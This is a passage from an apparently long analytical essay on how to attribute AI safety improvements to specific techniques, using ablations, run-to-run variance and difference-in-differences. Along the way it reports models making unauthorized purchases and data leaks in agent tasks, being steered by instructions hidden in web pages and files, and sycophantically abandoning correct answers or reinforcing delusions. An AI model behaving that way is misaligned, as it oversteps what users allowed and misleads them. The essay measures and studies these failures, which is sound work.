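Most of this interaction would occur even if search removed the same share of each model's errors. Search halves the old model's errors. If it also halved the new model's, they would fall from 25% to 12.5%, and the interaction would be 7.5 points. The other 2.5 points arise because search removes a smaller share of the new model's errors.

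The new model therefore accounts for between 5 and 15 points of the 25-point improvement, depending on whether we add it after search or before. Shapley shares are one way to get a single figure. The range matters less if the old product already had search, because its users would have seen errors fall from 20% to 15%, a 5-point improvement from the new model.

Some training techniques work by changing how a model uses search, such as rewarding it for searching when it is unsure or for reading a page before citing it. These techniques could make a large difference in the column with search and none in the column without it. The investigator should give both models the same search tool but let each decide when and how to use it, since forcing them to make identical searches would remove part of the technique's effect.

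The test also needs enough questions. With 500 questions and four independent runs, the margin of error would be almost 5 points for the new model's effect, which is itself 5 points, and more than 7 points for the interaction. Each additional factor doubles the number of combinations, so comparing two reasoning settings as well would take eight runs.

HalluHard tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning. The average hallucination rate for GPT-5 was 71.8% without reasoning and 64.8% with it. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 58.8% and 53.8%. The newer model therefore lowered the rate by 13 points without reasoning and 11 with it, while reasoning lowered it by 7 points for GPT-5 and 5 for GPT-5.2. The two effects overlapped by only 2 points, so most of the 18-point difference between GPT-5 without reasoning and GPT-5.2 with it came from the change of model.

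Fan and colleagues did not test GPT-5 with search, so the result for one of the four combinations of model and search is missing. The rate was 64.8% for GPT-5-thinking without search and 38.2% for GPT-5.2-thinking with it, a difference of 26.6 points. Changing the model first lowers the rate by 11.0 points, and then adding search lowers it by the other 15.6. Without the missing result, nobody can tell how much the new model helped people who already had search.

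### When instructions do the work

OpenAI has published a complete set of four results for a different part of the system, the instructions. It tested how often its models caused unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases and data leaks, while doing tasks in email, sales and other workplace software. It ran each model with and without a written policy on when to stop and ask for the user's approval.

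| Unwanted outcomes | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all types | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all types | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorized transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Astra improves on Sol by 15.4 points without the policy and by 5.0 points with it. Users get the models with the policy by default, so the smaller figure better reflects what changed for them. However, OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so the rates in normal use are probably much lower.

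For transactions, adding written instructions to the old model, Sol, lowered its rate to 7.4%, nearly as low as the 6.8% for the new model, Astra, without them. OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow the policy, so the training may have taught it to do by default much of what Sol did only when instructed. But Astra differs from Sol in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from that training.

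### Filters outside the model

Most of OpenAI's safety tests for Astra left out the filters and other safeguards in its products, so the results are better evidence about training but don't show how hard the product is to misuse. Testers who attack the finished product measure the combined effect of training and safeguards.

Suppose an old model complies with 20% of harmful requests and a filter misses 10% of its harmful replies. Users get a harmful reply to 2% of harmful requests. If better training halves the model's compliance to 10% and the filter still misses 10%, the rate for users falls to 1%. The training lowers harmful compliance by 10 percentage points in the model but only 1 percentage point in the product.

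The benefit could be even smaller. The requests that still get past the new model may be the best disguised, and the filter may miss a larger share of the harmful replies to them. If it missed 20% of the new model's harmful replies, users would still get a harmful reply to 2% of requests, so the product would be no safer even though the training had made the model safer.

Other comparisons combine the effects of training and safeguards. The security company Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in websites and files could make OpenAI's models take harmful actions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. OpenAI describes the version of Astra in this test as "safeguards-enabled" but does not describe Sol's safeguards, so outsiders can't credit the 18.5-point difference to training alone.

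A filter can change which model answers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic used classifiers to screen prompts to Claude Fable 5 for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI model engineering. Fable 5 never received the flagged prompts. In some cases the user got a refusal. In Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The coding app Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had replied. In a test of dangerous biology questions, many of the results attributed to Fable 5 could have come from the classifiers or Opus 4.8.

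The system can also treat users differently. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests from people it has flagged as potentially high risk. A researcher who sends hundreds of jailbreaks from one account might be flagged, and would then be testing a stricter system than most people use.

### The programming interface and the chat product

Most researchers send their questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets software call a model directly, but most people use a chat product, where the developer may add its own instructions, filters and memory of earlier conversations. Results from the API may therefore not hold for the chat product, or the reverse.

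*LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-5. The researchers used the two API models that OpenAI provides for studying ChatGPT's behavior, so they had reason to expect similar results from the API and ChatGPT. They took 14 opening prompts about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience from an earlier benchmark, SpiralBench, and had another model, Kimi K2, play the user for 20 turns. They ran every prompt on both models through both interfaces, for a total of 56 conversations. Two research assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviors, including flattery and reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, including disagreeing with the user and suggesting outside help.

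GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the chat product, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 showed more harmful behavior in the chat product than through the API, but the difference was smaller than for GPT-4o.

These differences change the apparent size of the improvement. If we call GPT-5's level of harmful behavior in the chat product 1, its level through the API was below 1, while GPT-4o's was 3 in the chat product and nearly 6 through the API. The improvement was therefore about 2 units in the chat product and about 5 through the API. Someone who used only the API would have greatly overestimated how much ChatGPT had improved for its users.

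Mixing API and chat results is just as misleading. Comparing GPT-4o through the API with GPT-5 in the chat product would also show an improvement of about 5 units, but almost 3 of them would come from the change of interface.

The exact ratios are uncertain because each combination had only 14 conversations and the two graders' overall scores correlated only moderately (0.52). GPT-5's behavior through the API had also reversed within two months, so some of the gap between interfaces may come from different versions of the model. The study also doesn't identify which part of ChatGPT made the difference. One possibility is OpenAI's practice of switching sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which outsiders can't reproduce at scale through the API.

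A trend measured only through the API can still be accurate for the chat product if the gap between API and chat results stays constant, because the gap cancels out when we subtract one model's result from the other's. But the gap changed direction from GPT-4o to GPT-5. An investigator can check for such changes by running a small sample of the API test conversations through the chat product each time a new model comes out. They have to do this while the old product is still available, because saved API results can't show what its users were getting.

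## What published ablations show, and how few there are

A developer can measure the effect of search, instructions and filters by switching them off after training, but measuring the effect of a training technique, such as abstention training, requires training a second model without it. Researchers have published careful experiments of this kind, mostly on open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Such experiments are rare for the models that most people use.

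### What the two models must have in common

Researchers call the two versions the arms of the experiment. Five things should be the same in both:

- The starting checkpoint. If one arm starts from a better pretrained model, the technique gets credit for the better start.
- The amount of data. Filtering out 20% of the training examples also shortens training, so the fair comparison is with a model that lost a random 20%.
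- The computation. If a technique needs five times as much computing, the other arm should spend the extra computing on ordinary training.
- The tuning effort. Researchers may try five settings of their own technique and only one of the baseline. The best of the five will then look better partly by chance, as the best of several checkpoints does.
- The evaluation. Both arms need the same questions, graders and reasoning settings, and the same attacks, which nobody should have developed against only one of them.

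The result also depends on what else is in the recipe. Suppose a researcher tests abstention training in two ways.

| Recipe | False answers |
|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 50% |
| Simple baseline plus abstention training | 35% |
| Finished recipe without abstention training | 24% |
| Finished recipe | 20% |

Adding abstention training to the simple baseline lowers false answers by 15 points. Removing it from the finished recipe raises them by only 4, because the other techniques already prevent most of the same errors. Both are valid ablations, but only the second shows what would have happened if the developer had left abstention training out of this release. A researcher who tests a new technique on a simple recipe will get the larger figure, and it would be a mistake to apply that figure to a commercial model that already has many other safeguards.

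### Moving safety training into pretraining

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to predict false and abusive text along with the rest. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, tried to correct this during pretraining. Their model reads the start of a document and writes up to 16 continuations of 128 tokens (words or parts of words). An existing assistant model judges these continuations and, in some versions, also the original text or a safer rewrite of it. Training then makes the best continuation more likely and the worst one less likely.

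The method was applied to a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had already finished ordinary pretraining. Higher scores are better. The two columns come from separate experiments with different training data.

| Model | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.3 | 76.9 |
| After more ordinary pretraining | 44.0 | 75.5 |
| After the new method | 57.6 | 91.1 |

The paper's headline figures are relative improvements of 36.2% in factuality and 18.5% in safety over the starting model, which had less training. A better baseline is the model that had more ordinary pretraining on the same dataset, and against it the improvements are 31% and 21%. The safety improvement is larger against this baseline because ordinary pretraining had slightly reduced safety. The researchers had selected documents with unsafe content for that experiment, which caused the drop.

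Even this comparison doesn't hold computation fixed, because writing and judging 16 continuations takes far more of it than predicting the next word. In the factuality experiment, GPT-OSS-120B also both judged the continuations during training and graded most of the final tests, so the trained model may partly have learned what this judge accepts. Scores on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which need no judge, rose by 6 to 7 points over the better baseline. That is good evidence of a real effect, though a smaller one than the average gain of 13.6 points.

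Tan and colleagues also trained models from scratch, which let them test parts of the method separately. The safety score was 85.2 with ordinary pretraining, 96.7 when the model only learned to predict the safer rewrites, and 97.5 with the best version that used a judge. The simpler technique of training on rewrites therefore achieved 11.5 of the full method's 12.3-point improvement. The judge mattered much more for the quality of the writing. On ordinary documents, graders preferred the new model's text to the original Llama model's 32.4% of the time with the judge and 1.6% of the time with rewrites alone.

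### Taking examples out of post-training

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) removed part of a finished recipe, Tülu 3, which is a public set of 939,343 post-training examples. Earlier research had found that harmless-looking examples can make a model easier to jailbreak, and that a small part of the data causes most of this effect.

The researchers looked for such examples using gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model's parameters. They calculated gradients for every Tülu 3 example and for 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset, then removed the 20% of Tülu 3 examples whose gradients most resembled those of the unsafe answers. They named the remaining data SafeTulu.

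The study trained four models on SafeTulu and on several alternatives, three times each with different seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices). It then tested the models with a program that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | All examples | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by an AI judge | SafeTulu |
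|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The random removals make this a good experiment. For Llama 3.1 8B, SafeTulu lowered the attack success rate by 4.7 points, but removing random examples lowered it by 2.0, so choosing the right examples accounts for only 2.7 points. For Qwen, random removal raised the rate, so the choice of examples accounts for 15 points instead of the 10.7 that a comparison with the full dataset would suggest.

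Scores on tests of general ability, mathematics, coding and medicine mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data. A second attack, which spreads a harmful request over a conversation, also succeeded least often with SafeTulu. But for Llama 3.1 8B the difference was 4 points, which could be due to chance given the standard errors of 1.5 and 2.3 points.

The filter removed about 40% of the examples in WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two parts of Tülu 3 meant to teach refusal. Models trained on the resulting dataset, SafeTulu, nevertheless resisted attacks better, so a developer's statement that it used more safety data is weak evidence that the data made its model safer.

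The experiment shows that the filter worked, but not which feature of the removed examples caused the harm. The removed examples more often included simple arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to run code. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive and propose removing only the examples with failed code to see whether attacks become less successful.

### Changing what training rewards

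Experiments on rewards can be the cleanest ablations, because researchers can keep the model and the questions the same and change only the score for one kind of answer. *TruthRL* did this by comparing a reward scheme that scores an abstention the same as a hallucination with one that scores it higher.

*KnowRL* (2025) tests a larger change, checking facts at each step of a model's reasoning and including the result in the reward. This reduced incorrect outputs by 20.3 percentage points while preserving reasoning ability. As with SimpleQA, the investigator would need the abstention rate to know whether the model gave more right answers or just fewer answers.

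*Mask-DPO* (2025) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Ordinary training on such pairs rewards any false sentences in the better answer and penalizes true ones in the worse answer. Mask-DPO ignores those sentences. The factuality score of a model with 8 billion parameters rose from 49% to 78%, higher than that of a model with 70 billion. But 49% was the score before any training on the pairs, so the 29-point gain includes whatever ordinary training would have achieved. Measuring the effect of ignoring those sentences requires a comparison with training on whole answers. In studies that make this comparison, sentence-level training also does better.

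### How much two runs of one recipe differ

Two models trained with the same recipe can have different jailbreak rates. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took 75 models that another group had pretrained on 25 data recipes, with three seeds per recipe. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, which produced 150 models of a billion parameters each. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

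They divided the variance in how often jailbreaks worked among three sources.

| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The central estimate is that about half of the differences between models had nothing to do with the recipe, though the intervals are wide. A single model's jailbreak rate estimated its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the standard deviation of the recipes' own averages, which was 3.5 points. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, the order disagreed with the six-model averages 23.4% of the time. Many published comparisons of training data could contain the same kind of error.

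Using the same seed for both arms doesn't solve the problem in pretraining. When the researchers pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, the prompts that broke the new models matched those that broke the original only slightly better than if the seed had been different. Tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out calculations are enough to make two runs diverge.

Chance also affects which attacks work. The prompts came partly from 91 attack templates, each of which can be used with many harmful requests. The best template against one model was still the best in 67% of cases when only the post-training seed changed, but in only 27% when the pretraining run changed. The 10% of prompts that worked best against one model worked about 7% less often against a model from another pretraining run of the same recipe. So if testers in an ablation developed their attacks against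 the model trained without a technique, the model trained with it would look safer even if the technique did nothing.

These were small models, and larger ones may vary less. The automatic grader also missed many refusals, so it put the average jailbreak success rate at 52.8%, which a check against human labels lowered to 27.8%. The researchers allowed for this error when they split the variance among its sources, and human labels on four models supported the finding that models from different pretraining runs are vulnerable to different prompts.

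### How many runs an ablation needs

The size of this random variation determines how many times a researcher has to train each arm. For a test with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the approximate number is:

runs per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation between runs ÷ effect)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Suppose the standard deviation is 4 points, close to the 3.44 in the jailbreak experiment, and the technique lowers the failure rate by 5 points. The formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.64, which is about 10 runs per arm, or 20 in total. The required number is slightly higher because researchers estimate the standard deviation from the same runs.

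| Real effect | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 3 |
| 5 points | 10 |
| 2 points | 63 |

An experiment with three runs per arm can reliably detect an effect of at least about 9 points. With one run per arm, the effect would have to be at least about 16 points, and the experiment itself wouldn't show how much results vary between runs.

More test questions give a more precise failure rate for one model, but only more training runs can show how much that rate varies when the same recipe is repeated.

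Researchers testing a post-training technique can save a lot of compute by starting both arms from the same pretrained checkpoint, which removes variation between pretraining runs from the comparison. In Chang and colleagues' results, the post-training seed accounts for 19 of the 51 percentage points of variance due to chance. That implies a standard deviation of roughly 2.1 points instead of 3.44, so detecting a 5-point effect would take about three runs per arm instead of seven or eight. However, the result applies to only one checkpoint, and the technique might work better or worse on another.

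### Following sycophancy through the training stages

Some developers of open models publish checkpoints from several stages of training, so outsiders can find the stage at which a behavior appears without having to train a model. Post-training often consists of fine-tuning on example answers, followed by preference optimization on pairs of better and worse answers. Two studies from October 2026 used such checkpoints to look for the stage at which sycophancy appears.

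*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages on multiple-choice questions. In one test, the prompt included a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B." In another, the user objected after the model had answered.

They separated how far a suggestion moved a model from how firmly the model held its answer. The model's lead is the difference in log-probability between its own answer and the suggested one, and the push is how much of that lead the suggestion removes:

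push = lead without the suggestion − lead with the suggestion

A model switches to a suggested answer only if the suggestion shifts its preference by at least as much as its original answer's lead over the suggested one. Post-training made these leads between about two and twenty times larger, so post-trained models switched less often even when the suggestion shifted them just as far. Someone who counted only changed answers would conclude that post-training had reduced this form of sycophancy. Larger leads also make a model harder to correct when it is wrong.

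Models deferred to suggestions before post-training. Pretrained models gave more weight to a suggestion from a professor than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Across ten comparisons like this one, the pretrained and released models gave more weight to the same source in 196 of 200 cases.

The tendency to give in to an objection developed differently during training. When the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the three pretrained models that could be tested this way mostly kept their correct answers. The released models gave up more than half of the answers they held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. In Tülu 3, models gave in most after fine-tuning, and preference optimization reduced the tendency. In OLMo 2, the tendency grew at every stage, including preference optimization. The claim that preference optimization causes sycophancy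 is therefore consistent with the OLMo 2 results but contradicted by those from Tülu 3.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed many more checkpoints, 741 from 30 lineages, of which 504 came from pretraining. They showed each model a short account of something a person had done, together with an answer in the model's name that called the act wrong or acceptable. The user then stated the opposite opinion or wrote something neutral, and the model answered again. The measure subtracts the changes that happen without pressure:

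capitulation = share of verdicts changed after an opposing opinion − share changed after a neutral message

The subtraction matters because some models change many of their verdicts even after a neutral message. OLMo 3 7B changed 46% of them when tested after its first pretraining stage.

Capitulation rose at different stages of training in different models. In OLMo 3 7B, it jumped from 24 to 59 points before post-training, within 2,000 training steps and just after the developers added text containing instructions. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until fine-tuning raised it from 10 to 27 points. Capitulation fell in the Instruct version of OLMo 3 7B and rose in the Think version, although both were built from the same pretrained model.

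The two studies seem to disagree about whether pretrained models give in to users, but they used different tests. Yao and colleagues let the models choose their own answers, then challenged the correct ones with an objection that named no alternative. Huang and Cai asked about moral judgments, supplied the model's answer and had the user state an opposing view. They also included newer models whose pretraining data contained instructions. Either the tests or the models could explain the different results, so it would be too simple to say that pretraining or post-training causes sycophancy.

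Average rates also hid large differences between models built from the same base. In one account, a person baked peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. An opposing opinion raised Hermes 3's chance of abandoning its verdict on this account from 12% to 94%. It raised the chance from 49% to 60% for Meta's Instruct model, which was built from the same Llama 3.1 8B base. An ablation that reports only an average can therefore miss that a technique improves answers to some questions and worsens answers to others.

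These studies rule out causes in any stage later than the one where the behavior appeared. They don't identify the cause within a stage, because the developer changes the data, the training objective and the length of training together. Both papers acknowledge this. Some of these developers also publish their data, so a researcher could take the OLMo 3 checkpoint from just before the jump, repeat the next 2,000 steps without the instructions, and see whether the jump still occurs.

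### What leading developers publish

In system cards, OpenAI and Anthropic often compare a new model with its predecessor. Such a comparison is not an ablation, because the two models differ in many ways.

Developers publish some with-and-without comparisons. OpenAI has tested web browsing and a written approval policy this way, and Anthropic has tested the effect of suppressing a model's sense of being tested. All three can be switched on and off in a finished model, which takes few resources. A fourth comparison, from the Chinese company Moonshot, measures a change to training. Four examples are too few to show how common such comparisons are, and a proper count would have to cover every safety claim in each developer's latest system card. For each claim, two people could independently record whether it names a technique, whether it comes with results for the same model without that technique,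 and how many training runs the comparison includes. Angulo and colleagues used a similar method to count disclosures about leaked test questions.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. In an unusual comparison, the new model scored 90.5% on a hacking test with that material and 81% without it. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33%.

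Removing the material lowered the hacking score by 9.5 points, while the other changes raised it by 57.5. Without the third score, a reader would see only the 48-point rise between the two released models and might conclude that removing the material had failed. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 but had much more reinforcement learning, which could account for much of the increase.

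The 9.5-point difference is good evidence that the removal had some effect, but it is less certain than a published experiment with repeated runs. Maier notes that the announcement is a launch post, not a technical report. The estimate depends on whether the two versions were otherwise trained identically and on how much hacking scores vary by chance. If the standard deviation between runs were 4 points, two single runs would have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant by the usual test. The variation may well be smaller for such a large model.

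The comparison also doesn't measure willingness to help attackers. Jailbreak training changes which requests a model refuses, whereas Moonshot reduced the model's abilities. For a model with public weights, reducing ability has the advantage that users can't get the skill back simply by removing a refusal, though at 81%, most of the skill remains.

### Why there are so few

The most obvious reason for the shortage of published ablations is the computation they require. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten models with 7 billion parameters, each of which took about 15,000 chip-hours on A100s. An experiment with two arms of ten such runs each would take 300,000 chip-hours, or more than 12 days on a thousand chips. The most advanced models need far more computation per run, so no developer is likely to pretrain one 20 times to measure a technique's effect.

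That argument is weaker for post-training, where both arms of an ablation can start from the same checkpoint. Reddy and colleagues did 60 training runs, comparing five versions of their data on four models with three seeds each. A leading developer could afford something similar on its smaller models. Developers already use smaller models to choose their recipes, as König and colleagues describe, so they probably have many unpublished ablations.

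Companies may keep those results private because competitors could learn from them which techniques are worth copying and how much each one helps. For protections against misuse, the details can also help attackers, and the version without the protection can itself be dangerous. If Moonshot had released the version of K3.1 Pro that scored 90.5%, outsiders could have checked the comparison, but they would also have had access to the hacking skills that the company wanted to withhold.

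Release deadlines add to the problem. When several techniques look promising, a developer with a deadline has good reason to use them all at once. Finding out afterward which one worked doesn't make that model safer, and by then the team has usually started on the next model.

Researchers and companies also gain little from reporting that a technique did nothing, so published results make techniques look more effective than they are. Suppose a technique lowers jailbreak success by 2 points, and many teams test it with three runs per arm and a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard error of each team's estimate is about 3.3 points, so an improvement must be at least 6.4 points to be statistically significant. If only the teams with significant improvements publish, every published estimate will be more than three times the real effect.

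An investigator should therefore trust an ablation more when the researchers chose the analysis in advance, reported every run, and found the effect in several model families. SafeTulu lowered the success rate of the automated attack in all four models. A single significant result from a few runs of one small model justifies repeating the experiment, but it is too little evidence to estimate the technique's share of an industry-wide improvement.

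## Comparing developers and releases when no ablation exists

Outsiders cannot train a leading commercial model with and without a technique, but they can sometimes use differences in when developers adopt it. If one developer adopts a technique in 2025 and another does not, the second developer's models give a rough idea of how the first one's would have changed without it. Economists study the effects of laws in the same way when some states pass them and others don't.

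### Subtracting the change at a non-adopter

Suppose one developer adopts abstention training between two releases and another developer never does.

| | Earlier release | Later release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter's error rate | 40% | 22% | −18 points |
| Non-adopter's error rate | 38% | 30% | −8 points |

The difference-in-differences estimate is the adopter's change minus the non-adopter's:

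effect = (22 − 40) − (30 − 38) = −18 − (−8) = −10 points

Subtracting the non-adopter's 8-point reduction from the adopter's 18-point reduction leaves 10 points to attribute to the technique. The 8 points represent the reduction the adopter would have had without the technique, from better data, larger models and other general progress. If we looked only at the adopter, we would attribute all 18 points to the technique.

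Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues point out in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) that this is an estimate of the effect on the developers that adopted the technique. Another developer may not have adopted it because it worked badly on its models, so the 10 points may not apply to that developer.

The estimate depends on parallel trends, the assumption that both error rates would have fallen by the same 8 points if nobody had used the technique. The rates can start at different levels. The technique also must not have affected the earlier release, and *MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) adds that one party's adoption must not affect anyone else's results.

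"The same change" can mean the same number of percentage points or the same proportion. Suppose the non-adopter's rate falls from 20% to 10% and the adopter's from 60% to 30%. Comparing the changes in points credits the technique with a 20-point reduction, but both rates halved, so comparing proportional changes shows no effect. As Roth and colleagues explain, trends that are parallel on one scale are usually not parallel on the other, and it is often unclear which scale is right. The safest comparison is between developers with similar starting rates, because the choice of scale then matters less. In the first example, assuming equal proportional changes would give an effect of 9.6 points instead of 10.

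### Checking the assumption with earlier releases

Nobody can observe how the adopter's models would have changed without the technique. An investigator can check whether the two developers were improving at the same pace before the technique was adopted, but this takes at least two earlier releases from each. With only one, there is no earlier trend to compare, as *Investigating Impacts of Health Policies Using Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2023) notes in a study of antibiotic prescribing.

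Suppose that, one release further back, the adopter's error rate was 50% and the non-adopter's was 42%. This would mean that the adopter improved by 10 points before it used the technique, while the non-adopter improved by 4. If the adopter would have kept this 6-point advantage without the technique, the technique's estimated effect falls from 10 points to 4. Roth and colleagues describe a more cautious method, which assumes that without the technique the later difference in trends would have been at most 6 points in either direction. The estimated effect is then between 4 and 16 points.

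Even a perfect match in earlier releases doesn't prove that the trends would have stayed parallel. Roth and colleagues repeat an example about the heights of boys and girls, which rise together until about age 13 and then diverge. Someone who assumed the trends would stay parallel could wrongly conclude that bar mitzvahs, which boys have at 13, make them taller. Similarly, a developer could adopt abstention training in the same release in which it first trains a much larger model, and data from earlier releases wouldn't reveal that the two effects were mixed together.

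The check can also miss an existing difference in trends. Suppose the technique has no effect, the two developers' results diverge at a steady rate, and those results are equally noisy before and after adoption. If the check has a 50% chance of detecting the divergence, the main comparison has a 50% chance of showing a significant effect that doesn't exist, rather than the usual 5%.

### Mixing several developers into one comparison

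When there are several non-adopters, the investigator has to choose which to compare with the adopter, and the choice can determine the result. The synthetic control method instead calculates a mix of non-adopters to use as the comparison. Economists first used it to estimate how terrorism had affected the economy of the Basque Country, which they compared with a mix of other regions.

*Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (Lei and Sudijono, 2024) describes the synthetic control method. The investigator gives each non-adopter a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1, and chooses them so that the weighted average resembles the adopter as closely as possible before adoption. The investigator then compares the two after adoption. In this invented example, the best weights are 60% and 40%.

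| Error rate | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | After adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-adopter B | 40% | 35% | 30% | 26% |
| Non-adopter C | 65% | 60% | 55% | 41% |
| Mix of 60% B and 40% C | 50% | 45% | 40% | 32% |
| Adopter | 50% | 45% | 40% | 22% |

The mix matches the adopter exactly for three releases and then ends up 10 points higher, so the estimated effect is a 10-point reduction.

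A weighted average lies between the highest and lowest values that go into it. If the adopter already had the lowest error rate in the industry, no weighted average of the other developers' rates could match it. This may happen often, since a developer that works hard on hallucination is likely both to have a low rate and to adopt new techniques early.

### Why eight developers are too few

To judge whether a 10-point gap could be chance, investigators use a placebo test. They repeat the whole analysis for every other developer, pretending each time that this developer was the adopter. If large gaps also appear where nobody adopted anything, the real gap means little. The result is:

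p-value = number of developers with a gap at least as large as the adopter's ÷ number of developers

The adopter counts as one of the developers, so the numerator of the p-value is never below 1. With one adopter among eight developers, the smallest possible p-value is 1/8, or 0.125, so even a technique that removed every error could not reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Reaching it takes at least 20 developers. In a study of a Californian cigarette tax, the comparison covered 39 states and the p-value was 1/39, or 0.026, the smallest possible with that many states.

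More test questions would not help, because they don't add developers. Lei and Sudijono propose a version that leaves out two units at a time, which allows p-values between multiples of 1/8. With eight developers and a threshold of 0.05, the guaranteed limit on the false alarm rate is still 1 in 8, although the actual rate in simulations was often much lower.

The placebo test also assumes that every developer was equally likely to adopt the technique. Lei and Sudijono checked how much this assumption matters for the cigarette tax. In their version of the test, the result could lose significance if a state's chance of passing the tax differed from an equal chance by a factor of about 1.4. AI developers probably differ by more than that in how likely they are to adopt a given safety technique.

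Even with a p-value of 0.125, the result is some evidence that the technique worked, because the adopter improved more than any other developer, relative to its comparison. An ablation on a smaller model that also showed an improvement would make the case much stronger.

### What goes wrong with AI developers

These methods work best when the adopter changes one thing on a known date and nobody else reacts. AI developers rarely meet any of these conditions.

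Developers change many things in one release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company often tests many small training adjustments separately, then combines them into one update. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Difference-in-differences would measure the combined effect of everything that changed at the adopter but not at the comparison developer. If the adopter in the first example also used better data, and that data added 4 points, abstention training would have contributed only 6 of the 10 points.

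Developers also seldom disclose when they adopt a technique. Suppose the developer treated as a non-adopter had used abstention training too, and 5 of its 8 points came from it. General progress would then account for only 3 points, and the technique's effect at the adopter would be 15 points instead of 10. The estimate would also be too small if the adopter had already used an early form of the technique in its "before" release.

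A silent update can also make a "before" result out of date, even for a model with a date in its name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an average effect of 1.176 on its scale for a dated version of GPT-4o in May 2026, and exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper attributes the change to a silent update, although exact zeros can also come from a fault in the setup.

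Techniques can spread without being formally adopted. Researchers publish papers and change employers, and developers can train on text that other companies' models wrote. A model trained on answers from a model that was taught to abstain could learn to say "I don't know" too. The non-adopter then improves because of the adopter, and subtracting its improvement from the adopter's makes the technique look weaker than it is. This matters most for claims about the whole industry, because benefits to other developers are part of the technique's effect.

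Roth and colleagues warn that when no non-adopters remain, comparing recent adopters of a technique with earlier ones can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose abstention training lowers a new adopter's error rate by 5 points this year, while an earlier adopter that is still refining the technique uses it to lower its own rate by another 8 points. Subtracting the earlier adopter's change from the new adopter's makes the technique appear to raise errors by 3 points, although it helped both developers.

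A developer's reason for adopting a technique can also bias the comparison. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) analyzes how the way people or firms come to adopt something determines whether parallel trends can hold. For example, a developer may adopt a technique because its last release did badly. If the developer's usual error rate is 30% and one release reaches 40% through bad luck, the next release will probably return to about 30% even without the technique. Difference-in-differences would count those 10 points as an effect of the technique.

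An investigator could instead choose a non-adopter whose last result was as bad as the adopter's. This makes sense if developers adopt the technique mainly because of their last result. But if the non-adopter normally has a much lower error rate than the adopter, its bad result was probably a fluke, and its own recovery will hide some of the technique's benefit.

Bad results also tend to prompt several changes at once. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI announced new sycophancy tests, an extra testing phase with volunteers, and a rule that problems with a model's behavior could block a launch. It later added a reward against sycophancy to its training. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found less sycophancy in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o and linked the improvement to the public backlash. That explanation may well be right, but the backlash could have reduced sycophancy through any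 of these changes.

### Sycophancy over three generations of Gemini

In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) audited eight of Google's Gemini models from three generations. Each model answered 350 prompts that invited flattery or agreement, such as a demand to praise the user's invention. Keough gave the prompts on their own, with a short instruction to challenge false premises, and with a longer reasoning procedure. A separate run of a Gemini model scored each response for sycophancy from 1 (none) to 5.

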